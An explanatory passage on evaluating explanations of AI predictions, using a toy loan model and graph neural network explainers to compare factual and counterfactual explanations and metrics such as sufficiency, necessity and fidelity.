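# Evaluating factual explanations of AI predictions: sufficiency, reproducibility, stability and the contrast with counterfactual feasibility

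## Background: explaining a single prediction

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. Much of the work concerns single predictions, such as why a bank's model turned down a loan applicant or why a laboratory's model flagged a molecule as likely to cause mutations. A factual explanation identifies the parts of the input that account for the prediction. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input for which the model would have predicted something else. Researchers have written many programs that produce one or the other, but they have had more trouble agreeing on how to judge the results, because for most real models nobody knows the right explanation beforehand.

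Most of the models in question are classifiers, functions that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "grant" and "deny". Developers collect examples whose correct classes they know, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make its outputs match those classes as often as possible. The parameters then stay fixed when the model runs on new inputs. A neural network may have thousands or billions of parameters, few of which correspond to anything a person could name. So a developer can know that a model is right on nine out of ten new cases without knowing why it denied a particular applicant.

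In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) give three reasons to explain a model's predictions. Explanations can increase trust in the model, they make it more transparent where fairness, privacy or safety is at stake, and they let developers find systematic mistakes before the model is put into use. For example, an image-recognition system from 2017 had learned to look for a copyright tag that happened to appear in pictures of horses. A model like that can score well as long as the tags keep appearing.

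An explainer is a procedure that takes a trained model and an input and returns an explanation of the model's prediction. Most explainers are post-hoc, meaning they run after training and do not change the model's parameters. Many change the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. The alternative is to build a model that people can read more directly. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) studies networks that compare parts of the input with small learned patterns and predict from the similarity scores. Even these networks did not come with explanations of single predictions, so Proszewska and Siddharth had to write an explainer to find out which parts of an input had mattered.

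### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Real classifiers are too big for anyone to verify an explanation by reading the model, so it helps to have a toy. Suppose a bank's model looks at four yes-or-no features of an applicant:

- A: low income
- B: high debt
- C: a recent default
- D: renting a home

The model denies the loan if (A and B) or C. Feature D does not affect the decision. One applicant has all four features, so the model denies her the loan.

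Some later calculations also depend on how the features are distributed across applicants. The four features are independent, and each is present with probability 1/2. Half of all applicants therefore have a recent default, which is enough for a denial. Of the other half, a quarter are denied because they have both low income and high debt, which adds 12.5% of all applicants. The model therefore denies 62.5% of applicants, corresponding to ten of the sixteen possible combinations of features.

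The rule "(A and B) or C" explains the whole model. The applicant, who meets the rule both through A and B and through C, wants to know which of her own features account for her denial. Researchers call the first kind of explanation model-level (or global) and the second instance-level (or local). *GnnXemplar* (2025), which ran a user study of global explanations, told participants that a local method gives one explanation for every item classified, while a global method gives one for every class. Factual explanations, in the sense used here, are instance-level.

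### Scores and subsets

Many explainers return a number for each feature, and someone has to turn those numbers into a set of features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses "attribution" only for splitting one prediction into per-feature contributions, and treats explanation as a broader category that also includes counterfactuals, rules and examples.

The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain fairly among the players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that an exact calculation covers all 2^p sets of p features and is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast as p grows. The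 loan model has four features and therefore only sixteen sets, so its Shapley values can be calculated on paper.

The probability of denial is 0.625 before any of the applicant's features are known. Learning that she has a recent default (C) raises it to 1. Learning only that her income is low (A) raises it to 0.75, because denial would still require B or C. Each feature's score is the average change in probability from learning that feature, taken over all orders in which the features could be learned. C scores 5/24 (about 0.21), A and B score 1/12 each (about 0.08), and D scores 0. The four scores add up to 0.375, the difference between the starting probability of 0.625 and the final probability of 1.

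The usual way to get from scores to a subset is the top-k rule, which *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) states formally. The rule sorts the features by score and keeps the first k. For the applicant, k = 1 gives {C} and k = 3 gives {A, B, C}. With k = 2, the rule returns C plus either A or B, depending on how the program breaks the tie. That is a strange explanation, because the default is already enough for a denial and low income or high debt alone adds nothing to it. No value of k returns {A, B}, although low income and high debt would have led to a denial without a default. The same paper proposes an adaptive version that keeps enough top features to cover a chosen fraction of the total score, but this version can't return {A, B} either because it still works down the sorted list.

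*The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) argues that Shapley values and the smallest subsets of features that preserve a prediction are two different kinds of correct explanation, and that they can give different results even for trivial models. In one of its examples, the word "nice" has about three times the Shapley importance of "very" but is not in the minimal subset. The features with the highest Shapley values therefore do not necessarily form a minimal subset.

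The scores depend on the population as well as the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference distribution, not the effect of intervening on a feature. In the loan example, the reference distribution is the set of independent coin flips. If low income and high debt always went together, the overall denial rate would be 75% and C's score would fall from 5/24 to 1/12, the same as A's and B's, even though the model had not changed.

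### A molecule as a graph

Much of the measured evidence about factual explanations comes from models that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. One standard task is to predict whether a molecule is mutagenic, which here means that it causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*.

A graph neural network (GNN) makes such a prediction by passing information along the edges. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that describes it, such as which element it is. Ying and colleagues break each round into three steps. First, the network computes a message for each pair of neighbouring atoms. Then each atom combines the messages from its neighbours, and finally it uses the result to update its own numbers. For example, if a nitro group (NO2) is attached to a ring of carbon atoms, the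 ring carbon next to the group carries information about the nitrogen after one round. After two rounds, it also carries information about the two oxygens, which are not its direct neighbours. To classify the whole molecule, the network pools the numbers of all its atoms and feeds the result to a final layer.

Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that the order of an atom's neighbours makes no difference and that all nodes share the same update. One trained GNN can therefore run on molecules of any size.

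A factual explainer for a GNN selects some of a molecule's edges, and the atoms they join, as the explanation subgraph. The rest of the molecule is the residual graph. Nitro groups attached to carbon rings are known to make compounds mutagenic, so a good selection might include them. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the explainer RCExplainer, shows a molecule with two such groups in which the method gave its highest weights to the bonds between nitrogen and carbon. Model-level methods also find similar patterns. *XGNN* (2020) generates new graphs that the classifier labels "mutagenic", and carbon rings and nitro groups recur among them.

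Chemical knowledge is only a limited hint about what an explanation should show, because the model may have reached the correct class in some other way. Such a hint is also not always available. For example, *PAGE* (2024) includes a mutagenic molecule that contains none of the familiar patterns.

### One fit for all inputs, or one fit for each

A molecule with 20 bonds has 2^20 possible subsets of its bonds, a little over a million, and larger graphs have far too many to try. Explainers therefore approximate the search, and they differ in when they do the fitting.

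A transductive explainer fits itself to each input separately. GNNExplainer, the method that Ying and colleagues introduced, works like this. It gives every bond an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and runs the GNN on the weighted molecule. Then it changes the weights, step by step, to reduce the quantity

−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M), X)

where y is the class the GNN originally predicted, A is the table of which atoms share a bond, X holds the atoms' features, M holds one adjustable number per bond, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The quantity is small when the GNN still assigns a high probability to its original prediction. An added penalty on the sum of the weights pushes most of them towards zero. When the fitting stops, the explainer drops the bonds with low weights and returns the rest. The next molecule needs a new M, and the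 whole procedure starts again.

An inductive explainer is trained once, on a collection of inputs, and then applied to new ones. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, argued that refitting for every explanation is impractical when there are many predictions to explain. Their method, PGExplainer, replaces the free numbers in M with the output of a small neural network. For each bond, this network takes the numbers that the GNN has computed for the bond's two atoms and returns a score. Since the same small network scores every bond in every molecule, a molecule from outside the training collection needs no fitting. Its explanation depends on patterns learned from other molecules, whereas GNNExplainer optimises M for the molecule being explained.

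### The design of GNNX-Bench

Researchers who introduce an explainer usually test it against a few others on a few datasets, using measures they choose themselves. Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) set out to compare explainers under common conditions in *GNNX-BENCH*, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. Two earlier benchmarks, GraphFramEx and GraphXAI, together covered only three of the factual explainers that GNNX-BENCH tests and none of the counterfactual ones.

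Kosan and colleagues test seven factual explainers. GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and CF² are transductive, while PGExplainer, TAGExplainer, GEM and RCExplainer are inductive. The four counterfactual explainers are CF-GNNExplainer, CLEAR, CF² and RCExplainer. CF² and RCExplainer are in both groups, and each has a setting that balances factual against counterfactual aims. For the factual tests, Kosan and colleagues set both methods to pursue only the factual aim.

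The model under explanation is usually a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard kind of GNN. For whole graphs it has three layers, so each node's final numbers draw on nodes up to three edges away. To see whether explanations carry over between architectures, the benchmark also trains three other kinds of GNN (GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE), which differ mainly in how they combine messages. The factual comparisons rest on nine datasets:

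| Dataset | What one graph represents | Graphs | Average edges per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | Molecule, mutagenic or not | 188 | 20 |
| Mutagenicity | Molecule, mutagenic or not | 4,337 | 31 |
| AIDS | Molecule, active against HIV or not | 2,000 | 16 |
| NCI1 | Molecule, positive or negative in a lung-cancer screen | 4,110 | 32 |
| Proteins | Protein, enzyme or not | 1,113 | 73 |
| DD | Protein, enzyme or not | 1,178 | 716 |
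| IMDB-B | Actors who appeared together, in action or romance films | 1,000 | 97 |
| Reddit-B | Users replying to one another, in question-and-answer or discussion forums | 2,000 | 498 |
| Graph-SST2 | Sentence from a film review, positive or negative | 70,042 | 9 |

The first two names cause confusion, because Ying and colleagues use "MUTAG" for the set of 4,337 molecules that the benchmark calls Mutagenicity.

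To compare explainers at equal size, Kosan and colleagues apply the top-k rule to edges, ranking them by score and keeping the best k, often ten. Ten edges are half of an average Mutag molecule, about a tenth of an IMDB-B graph and less than 2% of a DD protein, so the degree of compression at the same k varies greatly between datasets.

Two features of the set-up affect how reliable the results are. First, the inductive factual explainers learn from the training graphs, which make up 80% of each dataset. The main results cover the whole dataset, so most of the scored graphs were also used for training. A separate run on test graphs alone checks whether this affects the scores. Second, SubgraphX searches through candidate subgraphs one molecule at a time and took about 26.5 hours for 435 molecules, or close to four minutes each. Kosan and colleagues therefore ran it only on test graphs, and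 they caution that the smaller sample may bias its results or make them noisy.

The counterfactual tests use five of the nine datasets, another set of 41,127 molecules, and three artificial graphs. Each artificial graph consists of small patterns, such as a five-node "house", attached to a larger random or tree-shaped graph. A node's class depends on whether it belongs to a pattern, so the correct explanation is known and a program can check an explainer's edges against it. None of the nine datasets in the table has known correct explanations.

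## What factual and counterfactual explanations each claim

When nobody knows the correct explanation beforehand, researchers can still spell out what an explanation claims about the model and then check the claim. Kosan and colleagues write both kinds of claim as optimisation problems. Let G be the input graph and Φ(G) the class that the GNN predicts for it. A factual explanation is the solution of

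G_S = argmin |E(G′)|, subject to G′ ⊆ G and Φ(G′) = Φ(G)

where |E(G′)| is the number of edges in G′. In words: take every subgraph of the input for which the GNN still predicts the original class, and pick the one with the fewest edges. A counterfactual explanation is the solution of

G* = argmin dist(G, G′), subject to G′ ∈ 𝒢 and Φ(G′) ≠ Φ(G)

where 𝒢 contains every graph that someone could make by altering G, and dist usually counts the altered edges while the set of nodes stays fixed. In words: take every altered graph for which the GNN predicts something else, and pick the one nearest the original. With more than two classes, a user can also ask for a particular new class.

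A factual explanation answers the question "why this prediction?" and a counterfactual explanation answers "what would have to differ?" *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives an example of each for a loan applicant called Alice. The factual explanation is that she is not eligible because her annual income is $20,000. The counterfactual explanation is that she would have been eligible if her income had been $35,000. Only the counterfactual explanation mentions an income that Alice doesn't have. This is the usual way to tell the two kinds apart, but they are more closely related than it suggests.

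### One applicant, two families of answers

The toy loan model denies anyone who has both low income (A) and high debt (B), or a recent default (C). The applicant has all three and also rents her home (D). Either {C} or {A, B} guarantees her denial. Under Kosan and colleagues' definition, the explanation is {C} because it is smaller. But {A, B} meets a weaker standard, subset-minimality, because neither A nor B guarantees a denial without the other. By that standard, she has exactly two factual explanations.

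To get the loan she would have to lose the default and also either the low income or the high debt. The minimal sets of changes are therefore {A, C} and {B, C}. This table shows which feature each factual explanation shares with each set of changes:

| | Change {A, C} | Change {B, C} |
|---|---|---|
| Keep {A, B} | A | B |
| Keep {C} | C | C |

No cell is empty. In fact, each family determines the other. A "hitting set" of a family is a set that overlaps with every member of that family. A hitting set of {A, C} and {B, C} must contain C, or else both A and B, so the minimal ones are {C} and {A, B}. Conversely, a hitting set of {C} and {A, B} must contain C and at least one of A and B, so the minimal ones are {A, C} and {B, C}.

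*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines a factual, or abductive, explanation as a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can be given new values to change the prediction while all the other features stay as they are. The paper proves that, for any input, the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

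The proof draws on Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. Suppose a sufficient set had no feature in common with some set of changes. Making those changes would leave the sufficient set intact, so the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. So every sufficient set overlaps with every set of changes. Conversely, suppose a set S overlaps with every minimal set of changes but isn't sufficient. Then some input agrees with the original on S but gets a different class. The features on which the two inputs differ must include a minimal set of changes that doesn't overlap with S, which contradicts the assumption.

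The theorem has conditions that most GNN explainers don't meet. A sufficient explanation must hold for every combination of the other features' values, including combinations that no real applicant has. Features must have finitely many values, so a quantity such as income has to be divided into intervals. Both kinds of explanation must be subset-minimal, whereas Kosan and colleagues ask for the smallest. A counterfactual must allow the prediction to change to any other class, so the theorem doesn't cover questions about a specific alternative, such as "why did the bank deny me instead of offering a smaller loan?" The theorem also relates the full set of sufficient explanations to the full set of counterfactual ones. A person who knows only that {C} is sufficient can infer that every successful change involves the default, but can't tell what else has to change.

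Ignatiev and colleagues note that changing a single feature can flip the prediction exactly when that feature occurs in every abductive explanation. The explanations {A, B} and {C} share no feature, so no single change would get the applicant her loan. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation if and only if it occurs in some contrastive one. A feature such as the rented home is therefore relevant to both kinds of explanation or to neither.

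Ignatiev and colleagues also tried the single-feature case on a classifier that separates real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For many of the pixels that other methods ranked as important, changing that pixel alone would flip the prediction. Some of these pixels were at the edge of the image, where the generated images often had a few grey pixels and the real ones seldom did, so the classifier had learned to use a defect of the generator.

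Most inputs have many explanations of each kind. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all of them for models made of several decision trees, on six datasets. The 1,000 cases in a German credit dataset had an average of 59 abductive and 67 contrastive explanations each. In a second lending dataset, the averages were about two of each. An explainer that returns one factual explanation for an applicant in the German dataset leaves out, on average, dozens of others that are just as correct.

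The two kinds can also differ a lot in how long they take to compute. For a single decision tree, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can find all contrastive explanations in polynomial time, but not all sufficient sets. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) uses the theorem to speed up the search for the smallest sufficient set. Finding the contrastive explanations first and then their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching directly, although the hitting-set step is itself NP-hard.

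A contrastive explanation names the features to change but not their new values, so it isn't quite a counterfactual. This makes no difference when the features are yes-or-no. Amgoud and Cooper give an example with three values per feature, in which a classifier picks an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. If it is freezing and the friend likes reading, the classifier picks the cinema. If "reading" is changed to "skiing", it picks the mountain, but if "reading" is changed to "climbing", it still picks the cinema. "The activity could have made a difference" is then true, but Amgoud and Cooper consider it useless to the person asking, who doesn't learn which activity would change the outcome. They count explanations of the form "if it were not the case that E" as counterfactuals, even though E is part of the actual input.

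### Necessity and sufficiency as a common vocabulary

The hitting-set theorem deals in guarantees. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, replace them with probabilities. Their account starts from four things: the model f, a probability distribution over inputs (the "context"), a list of candidate conditions (the "factors"), and an order of preference among the factors, such as shorter before longer. For a factor c and an outcome y they define

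- probability of sufficiency: PS(c, y) = P(f(z) = y | c holds for z)
- probability of necessity: PN(c, y) = P(c holds for z | f(z) = y)

If all sixteen combinations of loan features are equally likely, a recent default has a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 1, because it always leads to denial, and a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.8, because 80% of denied applicants have one. Low income combined with high debt also has a PS of 1, but its PN is only 0.4. Every denied applicant has a recent default, low income with high debt, or both. Watson and colleagues compare PS to a classifier's precision and PN to its recall.

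On this account, an explanation is a factor whose PS reaches a chosen threshold when no preferable factor does. With the threshold at 1, the loan model again gives {C} and {A, B}. At 0.75, {A, B} drops out and {A} and {B} each qualify separately, because three quarters of applicants with low income are denied. The applicant would then hear that her low income explains her denial, and whether that counts as true depends on the chosen threshold.

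Watson and colleagues treat a counterfactual as a sufficiency claim too: it gives the smallest change that is sufficient for the other outcome. In the loan model, having neither a low income nor a default is sufficient to get the loan, whatever the applicant's debt. So both kinds of explanation claim that a factor is sufficient for an outcome, but they differ in which outcome.

"Necessity" has two meanings here. Watson and colleagues' PN measures the share of routes to an outcome that pass through a factor. GNN researchers mostly follow another tradition, which Watson and colleagues trace to Judea Pearl's work on causation, and call a factor necessary if the outcome would disappear without it. The two definitions can give different results. For example, the applicant's default has a PN of 0.8, but removing it would not change her outcome.

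Watson and colleagues also show that a word can pass a sufficiency test without guaranteeing the prediction. They trained a network to classify film reviews, and it rated the word string "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" negative. When they replaced every other word with a placeholder, "choose" alone was enough for a negative rating, and so was "even". But replacing just "better" in the full string turned the rating positive, although "choose" and "even" were still there. So neither word guarantees a negative rating, and the hitting-set pattern fails because {choose} shares no word with the change {better}. The theorem requires the rating to hold for every way of filling in the other words, but each sufficiency test covered only one.

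### Putting both aims into one objective

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, argue that an explainer should pursue both factual and counterfactual aims. Their example is a mutagenic molecule that contains nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group attached. An explainer that only has to preserve the prediction can select the nitrobenzene along with bonds from other rings. It could even return the whole molecule, which trivially keeps the same prediction. An explainer that only has to change the prediction can select just three bonds, which is enough to break the nitrobenzene but doesn't show the full structure.

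The definition requires the smallest subgraph, so the complaint about the whole molecule doesn't apply to it. But the complaint still applies to explainers in practice, because they only approximate the definition.

Tan and colleagues' method, CF², learns a weight for every edge (M) and every node feature (F) by minimising

‖M‖₁ + ‖F‖₁ + λ(α·L_f + (1 − α)·L_c)

The first two terms are the sums of the weights and keep the explanation small. The other two are penalties. If y is the original class and s is its strongest rival, then

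L_f = max(0, γ + P(s | explanation) − P(y | explanation))

L_c = max(0, γ + P(y | rest) − P(s | rest))

With γ set to 0.5, the factual penalty L_f is zero when the original class scores at least 0.5 higher than its rival on the explanation alone. The counterfactual penalty L_c is zero when the rival scores at least 0.5 higher than the original class after the explanation is removed. λ is the weight of the penalties relative to the explanation's size, and α is the weight of the factual penalty relative to the counterfactual one, which Tan and colleagues set to 0.6. Finally, CF² keeps the edges and features with weights above 0.5.

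For the applicant in the loan model, the mixture gives the same answer as counterfactual reasoning alone. If the model's outputs are treated as probabilities of 0 or 1, {C} has size 1 and no factual penalty, but removing it leaves low income and high debt, so L_c is 1.5 and the total is 1 + 0.6λ. {A, C} has size 2 and no penalty of either kind, so its total is 2. For any λ above 5/3, {A, C} and {B, C} tie for the lowest total, and the smallest λ that Tan and colleagues report is 20. {A, C} is a slightly odd explanation, since low income contributes to a denial only when combined with high debt.

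An applicant with low income and high debt but no default gets the opposite result. Changing either feature would get her the loan, but only the two together are sufficient for denial, and the mixture selects {A, B}, the purely factual answer. Nitrobenzene resembles this second applicant, assuming the GNN needs the whole structure. Tan and colleagues' concern that counterfactual reasoning finds too little applies to predictions that require several parts to occur together. Factual reasoning finds too little when any one of several parts would be enough by itself.

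They tested CF² on 2,301 molecules, chosen so that a molecule is mutagenic exactly when it contains nitrobenzene:

| Explainer | Share of nitrobenzene edges found | Share of selected edges that belong to it | Average edges selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer (factual) | 85% | 60% | 15.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer (counterfactual) | 39% | 66% | 7.7 |
| CF² (both) | 89% | 65% | 15.0 |

The pattern fits their argument, but some of the gap between the first two rows comes from the size of the explanations. Tan and colleagues fixed GNNExplainer's output at 15 edges, while CF-GNNExplainer returned about half as many. The comparison between GNNExplainer and CF² is fairer and shows a modest gain. The selection of molecules also favours predictions that depend on a single structure, so the test contains few cases like the first loan applicant.

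*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reaches a similar view through a more theoretical analysis. It gives conditions under which sufficient and necessary features are the same or differ, and finds that changing the balance between sufficiency and necessity can reveal important features that either one alone would miss.

### Cases that strain the distinction

The first applicant's denial is overdetermined, meaning that more than one set of features would have produced it. If a loan officer gives her the smallest factual explanation, "you have a recent default", she may well conclude, wrongly, that she'll get the loan once the default drops off her record. The explanation is correct, because it means only that a default is enough for a denial, but people tend to hear "because of C" as "without C, no denial". The same thing could happen with a molecule that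 contains two nitro groups. If either group is enough for the GNN's prediction, the smallest explanation shows only one of them.

In other cases, removing a factual explanation also produces a counterfactual. If an applicant's only feature is a recent default, {C} is both her only factual explanation and the only set of changes that would flip the prediction. Kosan and colleagues call a factual explanation necessary when removing it from the graph flips the prediction, which makes the remaining graph a counterfactual. This counterfactual may not be the nearest one. For the applicant with only low income and high debt, removing the whole factual explanation {A, B} gets her the loan, but so would removing either feature alone. Similarly, if removing a ten-edge explanation flips the predicted class, the result is a counterfactual ten edges away, but there may be another only one edge away.

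Some researchers use "factual" differently, to mean another complete example with the same prediction, such as a second applicant whom the model also denied. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups in *Unifying VXAI*, and DFKI, the German research centre where they work, hosts an online version. Its page on counterfactuals requires a counterfactual to have a different predicted class from the original input, and a factual explanation to have the same one. This kind of factual explanation is much weaker. An applicant with only a default and an applicant with only low income and high debt are both denied, but they have none of these features in common, so pointing one to the other doesn't give a reason for either denial.

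An example with the same class can still be informative if it differs from the original in a telling way. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, survey semifactuals, which describe a change that would *not* have altered the outcome, such as "even if you doubled your stated income, you would still be refused the loan". Semifactuals can concern good outcomes too. *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys* (2024) gives the example of a successful applicant who could have asked for a longer term and still got the loan. The early work used real cases as semifactuals. For example, a doctor might justify sending home a patient with a moderate temperature by citing an earlier patient who was discharged with a much higher one. Aryal and Keane think a semifactual is more convincing when it describes a larger change, whereas a counterfactual is supposed to be as close to the original as possible.

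Semifactuals are hypothetical, like counterfactuals, but logically they are closer to factual explanations. If {A, B} guarantees a denial, then the model would deny the applicant even if she had no default, owned her home, or both. Each sufficient set therefore yields a group of semifactuals. A single semifactual doesn't establish a sufficient set, because it gives the model's output for only one changed input. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that semifactuals, unlike counterfactuals, still have no universally accepted formal definition.

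They also affect people differently. Aryal and Keane describe an experiment by the psychologists McCloy and Byrne about Philip, who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People who read "if only he had not chosen the sundae, he wouldn't have had a reaction" judged his choice to be more of a cause. People who read that he would have reacted even if he had chosen the banana split judged it to be less of one. The second judgment is reasonable for Philip because both desserts contain the ice cream, but an "even if" explanation could mislead in an overdetermined case. The bank could truthfully tell the first loan applicant, "Even without the default, we would have denied you." That may persuade her that the default hardly matters, although it is enough by itself for the bank to deny her application.

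### The hypothetical inputs behind a factual explanation

Tan and colleagues describe factual reasoning as "consistent with the fact" and counterfactual reasoning as inconsistent with it. This is true of the part of the input that the explainer keeps. But testing whether that part is sufficient requires running the model on it alone, which is an input that never occurred. Unless the explanation is the whole graph, the factual subgraph G_S is as hypothetical as the counterfactual graph G*. With molecules, the GNN has to classify a fragment, and its prediction may mean little if it never saw fragments in training.

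Under Ignatiev and colleagues' stricter definition, a factual explanation depends on more hypothetical inputs than a counterfactual does. The claim that {C} guarantees denial covers all eight combinations of the other three features, seven of which describe somebody other than the applicant. The claim that she would get the loan if she had neither the low income nor the default is about one hypothetical person. In logical terms, an abductive explanation must hold for *every* way of filling in the other features, while a contrastive explanation needs only *some* way of changing the features it names that alters the prediction.

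For the loan model, a program needs only one run instead of eight, because extra features can only push this model towards denial. If a default is enough for denial with everything else absent, it is enough whatever other features are present. This isn't guaranteed for GNNs. Suppose the bank adds a fifth feature, a guarantor, who cancels the effect of a default. For an applicant with a default and no guarantor, a run with only the default present gives a denial, so {C} passes. But an applicant with a default and a guarantor can get the loan, so {C} doesn't guarantee a denial, and a correct abductive explanation has to be "a default and no guarantor". An explanation subgraph couldn't express that, because it can contain only edges that are present.

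So a factual explanation still involves hypothetical inputs, even though it mentions only actual features. The two kinds of explanation differ in how people use those inputs. For a factual explanation, the altered input is only a test to run through the program, and nobody expects the applicant to become a person with a default and no other features. In a counterfactual explanation, the altered input is the answer the applicant receives, so she has to be able to reach it if she means to act on it.

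## Sufficiency and necessity

To check whether an explanation is sufficient, a researcher keeps the features it names, alters the others and runs the model again. Researchers disagree about how to alter the other features and how much the output may change, so the same explanation can count as sufficient in one paper and insufficient in another.

### Four versions of sufficiency

Kosan and colleagues use the simplest version. They delete every edge outside the explanation subgraph, run the GNN on what remains, and count how often the class stays the same:

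Sufficiency = (number of graphs with Φ(G_S) = Φ(G)) / (number of graphs)

This version ignores how confident the model is. Suppose a GNN gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.99 for a whole molecule and 0.51 for the explanation alone. The class is still "mutagenic", so the explanation counts as a full success. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024), which deals with graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes, argues that such scores saturate easily. It instead compares the full set of class probabilities for the whole input with the set for the explanation alone.

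A second version measures how far the probability falls. It comes from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers in which human annotators marked the snippets that support each answer. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, apply it to graphs as

sufficiency = f(G)_j − f(G′)_j

where G′ is the explanation and f(·)_j is the probability of the predicted class j. For the molecule above, the fall is 0.48. A low value is good here, whereas a high value is good in Kosan and colleagues' version. Many explainers return weights instead of a set, so Rathee and colleagues average the fall over five explanations, which contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the weights.

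The logical version requires the explanation to guarantee the prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra et al., 2025) defines a prime implicant of a graph G as a subgraph R that meets two conditions. The GNN must predict the original class for every subgraph of G that contains R, and no smaller part of R may have the same property. This is slightly weaker than the abductive explanations of the previous section, because the completions only put back parts that G already had. In the earlier example, a guarantor cancels the effect of a default. For an applicant with a default and no guarantor, {C} passes the graph version of the test, since putting back her own features never adds a guarantor.

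The probabilistic version asks only that most completions keep the class. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, write it as

P(f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S) ≥ 1 − δ

where x is the input, S is the explanation, z is a random input and δ is the tolerated share of failures. This is Watson and colleagues' probability of sufficiency with a threshold.

The loan model denies anyone with low income and high debt (A and B) or a recent default (C), and ignores whether they rent (D). For the applicant who has all four features, the tests come out like this:

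| Features kept | Others set to 0 | Random completions that lead to denial | Does every completion lead to denial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {C} | Denied | 100% | Yes |
| {A, B} | Denied | 100% | Yes |
| {A} | Granted | 75% | No |
| {D} | Granted | 62.5% | No |

The default passes every test. Low income fails when the other features are 0, but the denial holds in 75% of random completions. With renting, the denial holds in 62.5%, which is the same as the model's denial rate for all applicants. A threshold of 60% would still accept "you rent your home" as an explanation. A probabilistic score should therefore be reported alongside the base rate, which low income exceeds by only 12.5 percentage points.

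The choice of test matters just as much for real models. Bassan and colleagues ran Anchors, an explainer that looks for probably-sufficient sets of features, on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The prediction stayed the same in 97.5% of cases when an adversarial search altered the pixels outside the explanation, in 91.1% when random values replaced them, and in 16.1% when the researchers set them all to zero. Although the search was adversarial, it could change each pixel by only 0.12, so most of the digit stayed visible. Bassan and colleagues call this "robust" sufficiency, which is much weaker than a guarantee over all completions.

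None of these tests shows which features the model used. The web page for Salesforce's *ERASER* describes sufficiency as the extent to which the model used the extracted snippet for its prediction, which overstates what the test measures. Suppose the bank's program checks for a default first and stops if it finds one. It would never read this applicant's income or debt, yet {A, B} would still pass every test in the table.

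### Taking the explanation away

Necessity reverses the experiment. Kosan and colleagues remove the explanation, run the GNN on the residual graph R and count how often the class changes:

Necessity = (number of graphs with Φ(R) ≠ Φ(G)) / (number of graphs)

The probability version is called comprehensiveness. Rathee and colleagues write it as f(G)_j − f(G∖G′)_j, the fall in the probability of the original class when the explanation is removed. It has this name because a high value is supposed to show that the explainer selected everything the prediction needed. If a molecule has two nitro groups, either of which is enough for a "mutagenic" prediction, and the explainer selects only one, removing that group will hardly change the probability, so comprehensiveness will be low.

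The applicant's default is sufficient for a denial but not necessary, because the model would still deny her for low income and high debt without it. {A, C}, her low income and default, is both sufficient and necessary, because it guarantees a denial and removing it leaves only high debt and a rented home, which are not enough for a denial. For an applicant whose only features are low income and high debt, {A} is necessary but not sufficient.

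An explainer can therefore get a low necessity score either because it picked the wrong features or because it picked one of several good reasons for the prediction, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Fidelity plus and fidelity minus

GNN researchers often report the same two experiments under the name "fidelity". The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) uses Fidelity+ for the change after removing the explanation and Fidelity− for the change after keeping only the explanation. Each has an accuracy-based and a probability-based form. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) states that Fidelity+ measures necessity and Fidelity− measures sufficiency. A good score is high for Fidelity+ and low for Fidelity−, as the signs suggest.

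Other work uses the word differently. *Zorro* (2021), which introduced an explainer of the same name, proposed "RDT-Fidelity", the share of random completions that keep the class. That is a measure of sufficiency, and high is good. Here are the main names side by side:

| Name | What happens to the explanation | What the score measures | Good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (Kosan and colleagues) | Kept alone | Share of graphs that keep their class | High |
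| Sufficiency (*ERASER*) | Kept alone | Fall in class probability | Low |
| Fidelity− | Kept alone | Fall in accuracy or class probability | Low |
| RDT-Fidelity | Kept, with the rest randomised | Share of completions that keep the class | High |
| Necessity (Kosan and colleagues) | Removed | Share of graphs that change class | High |
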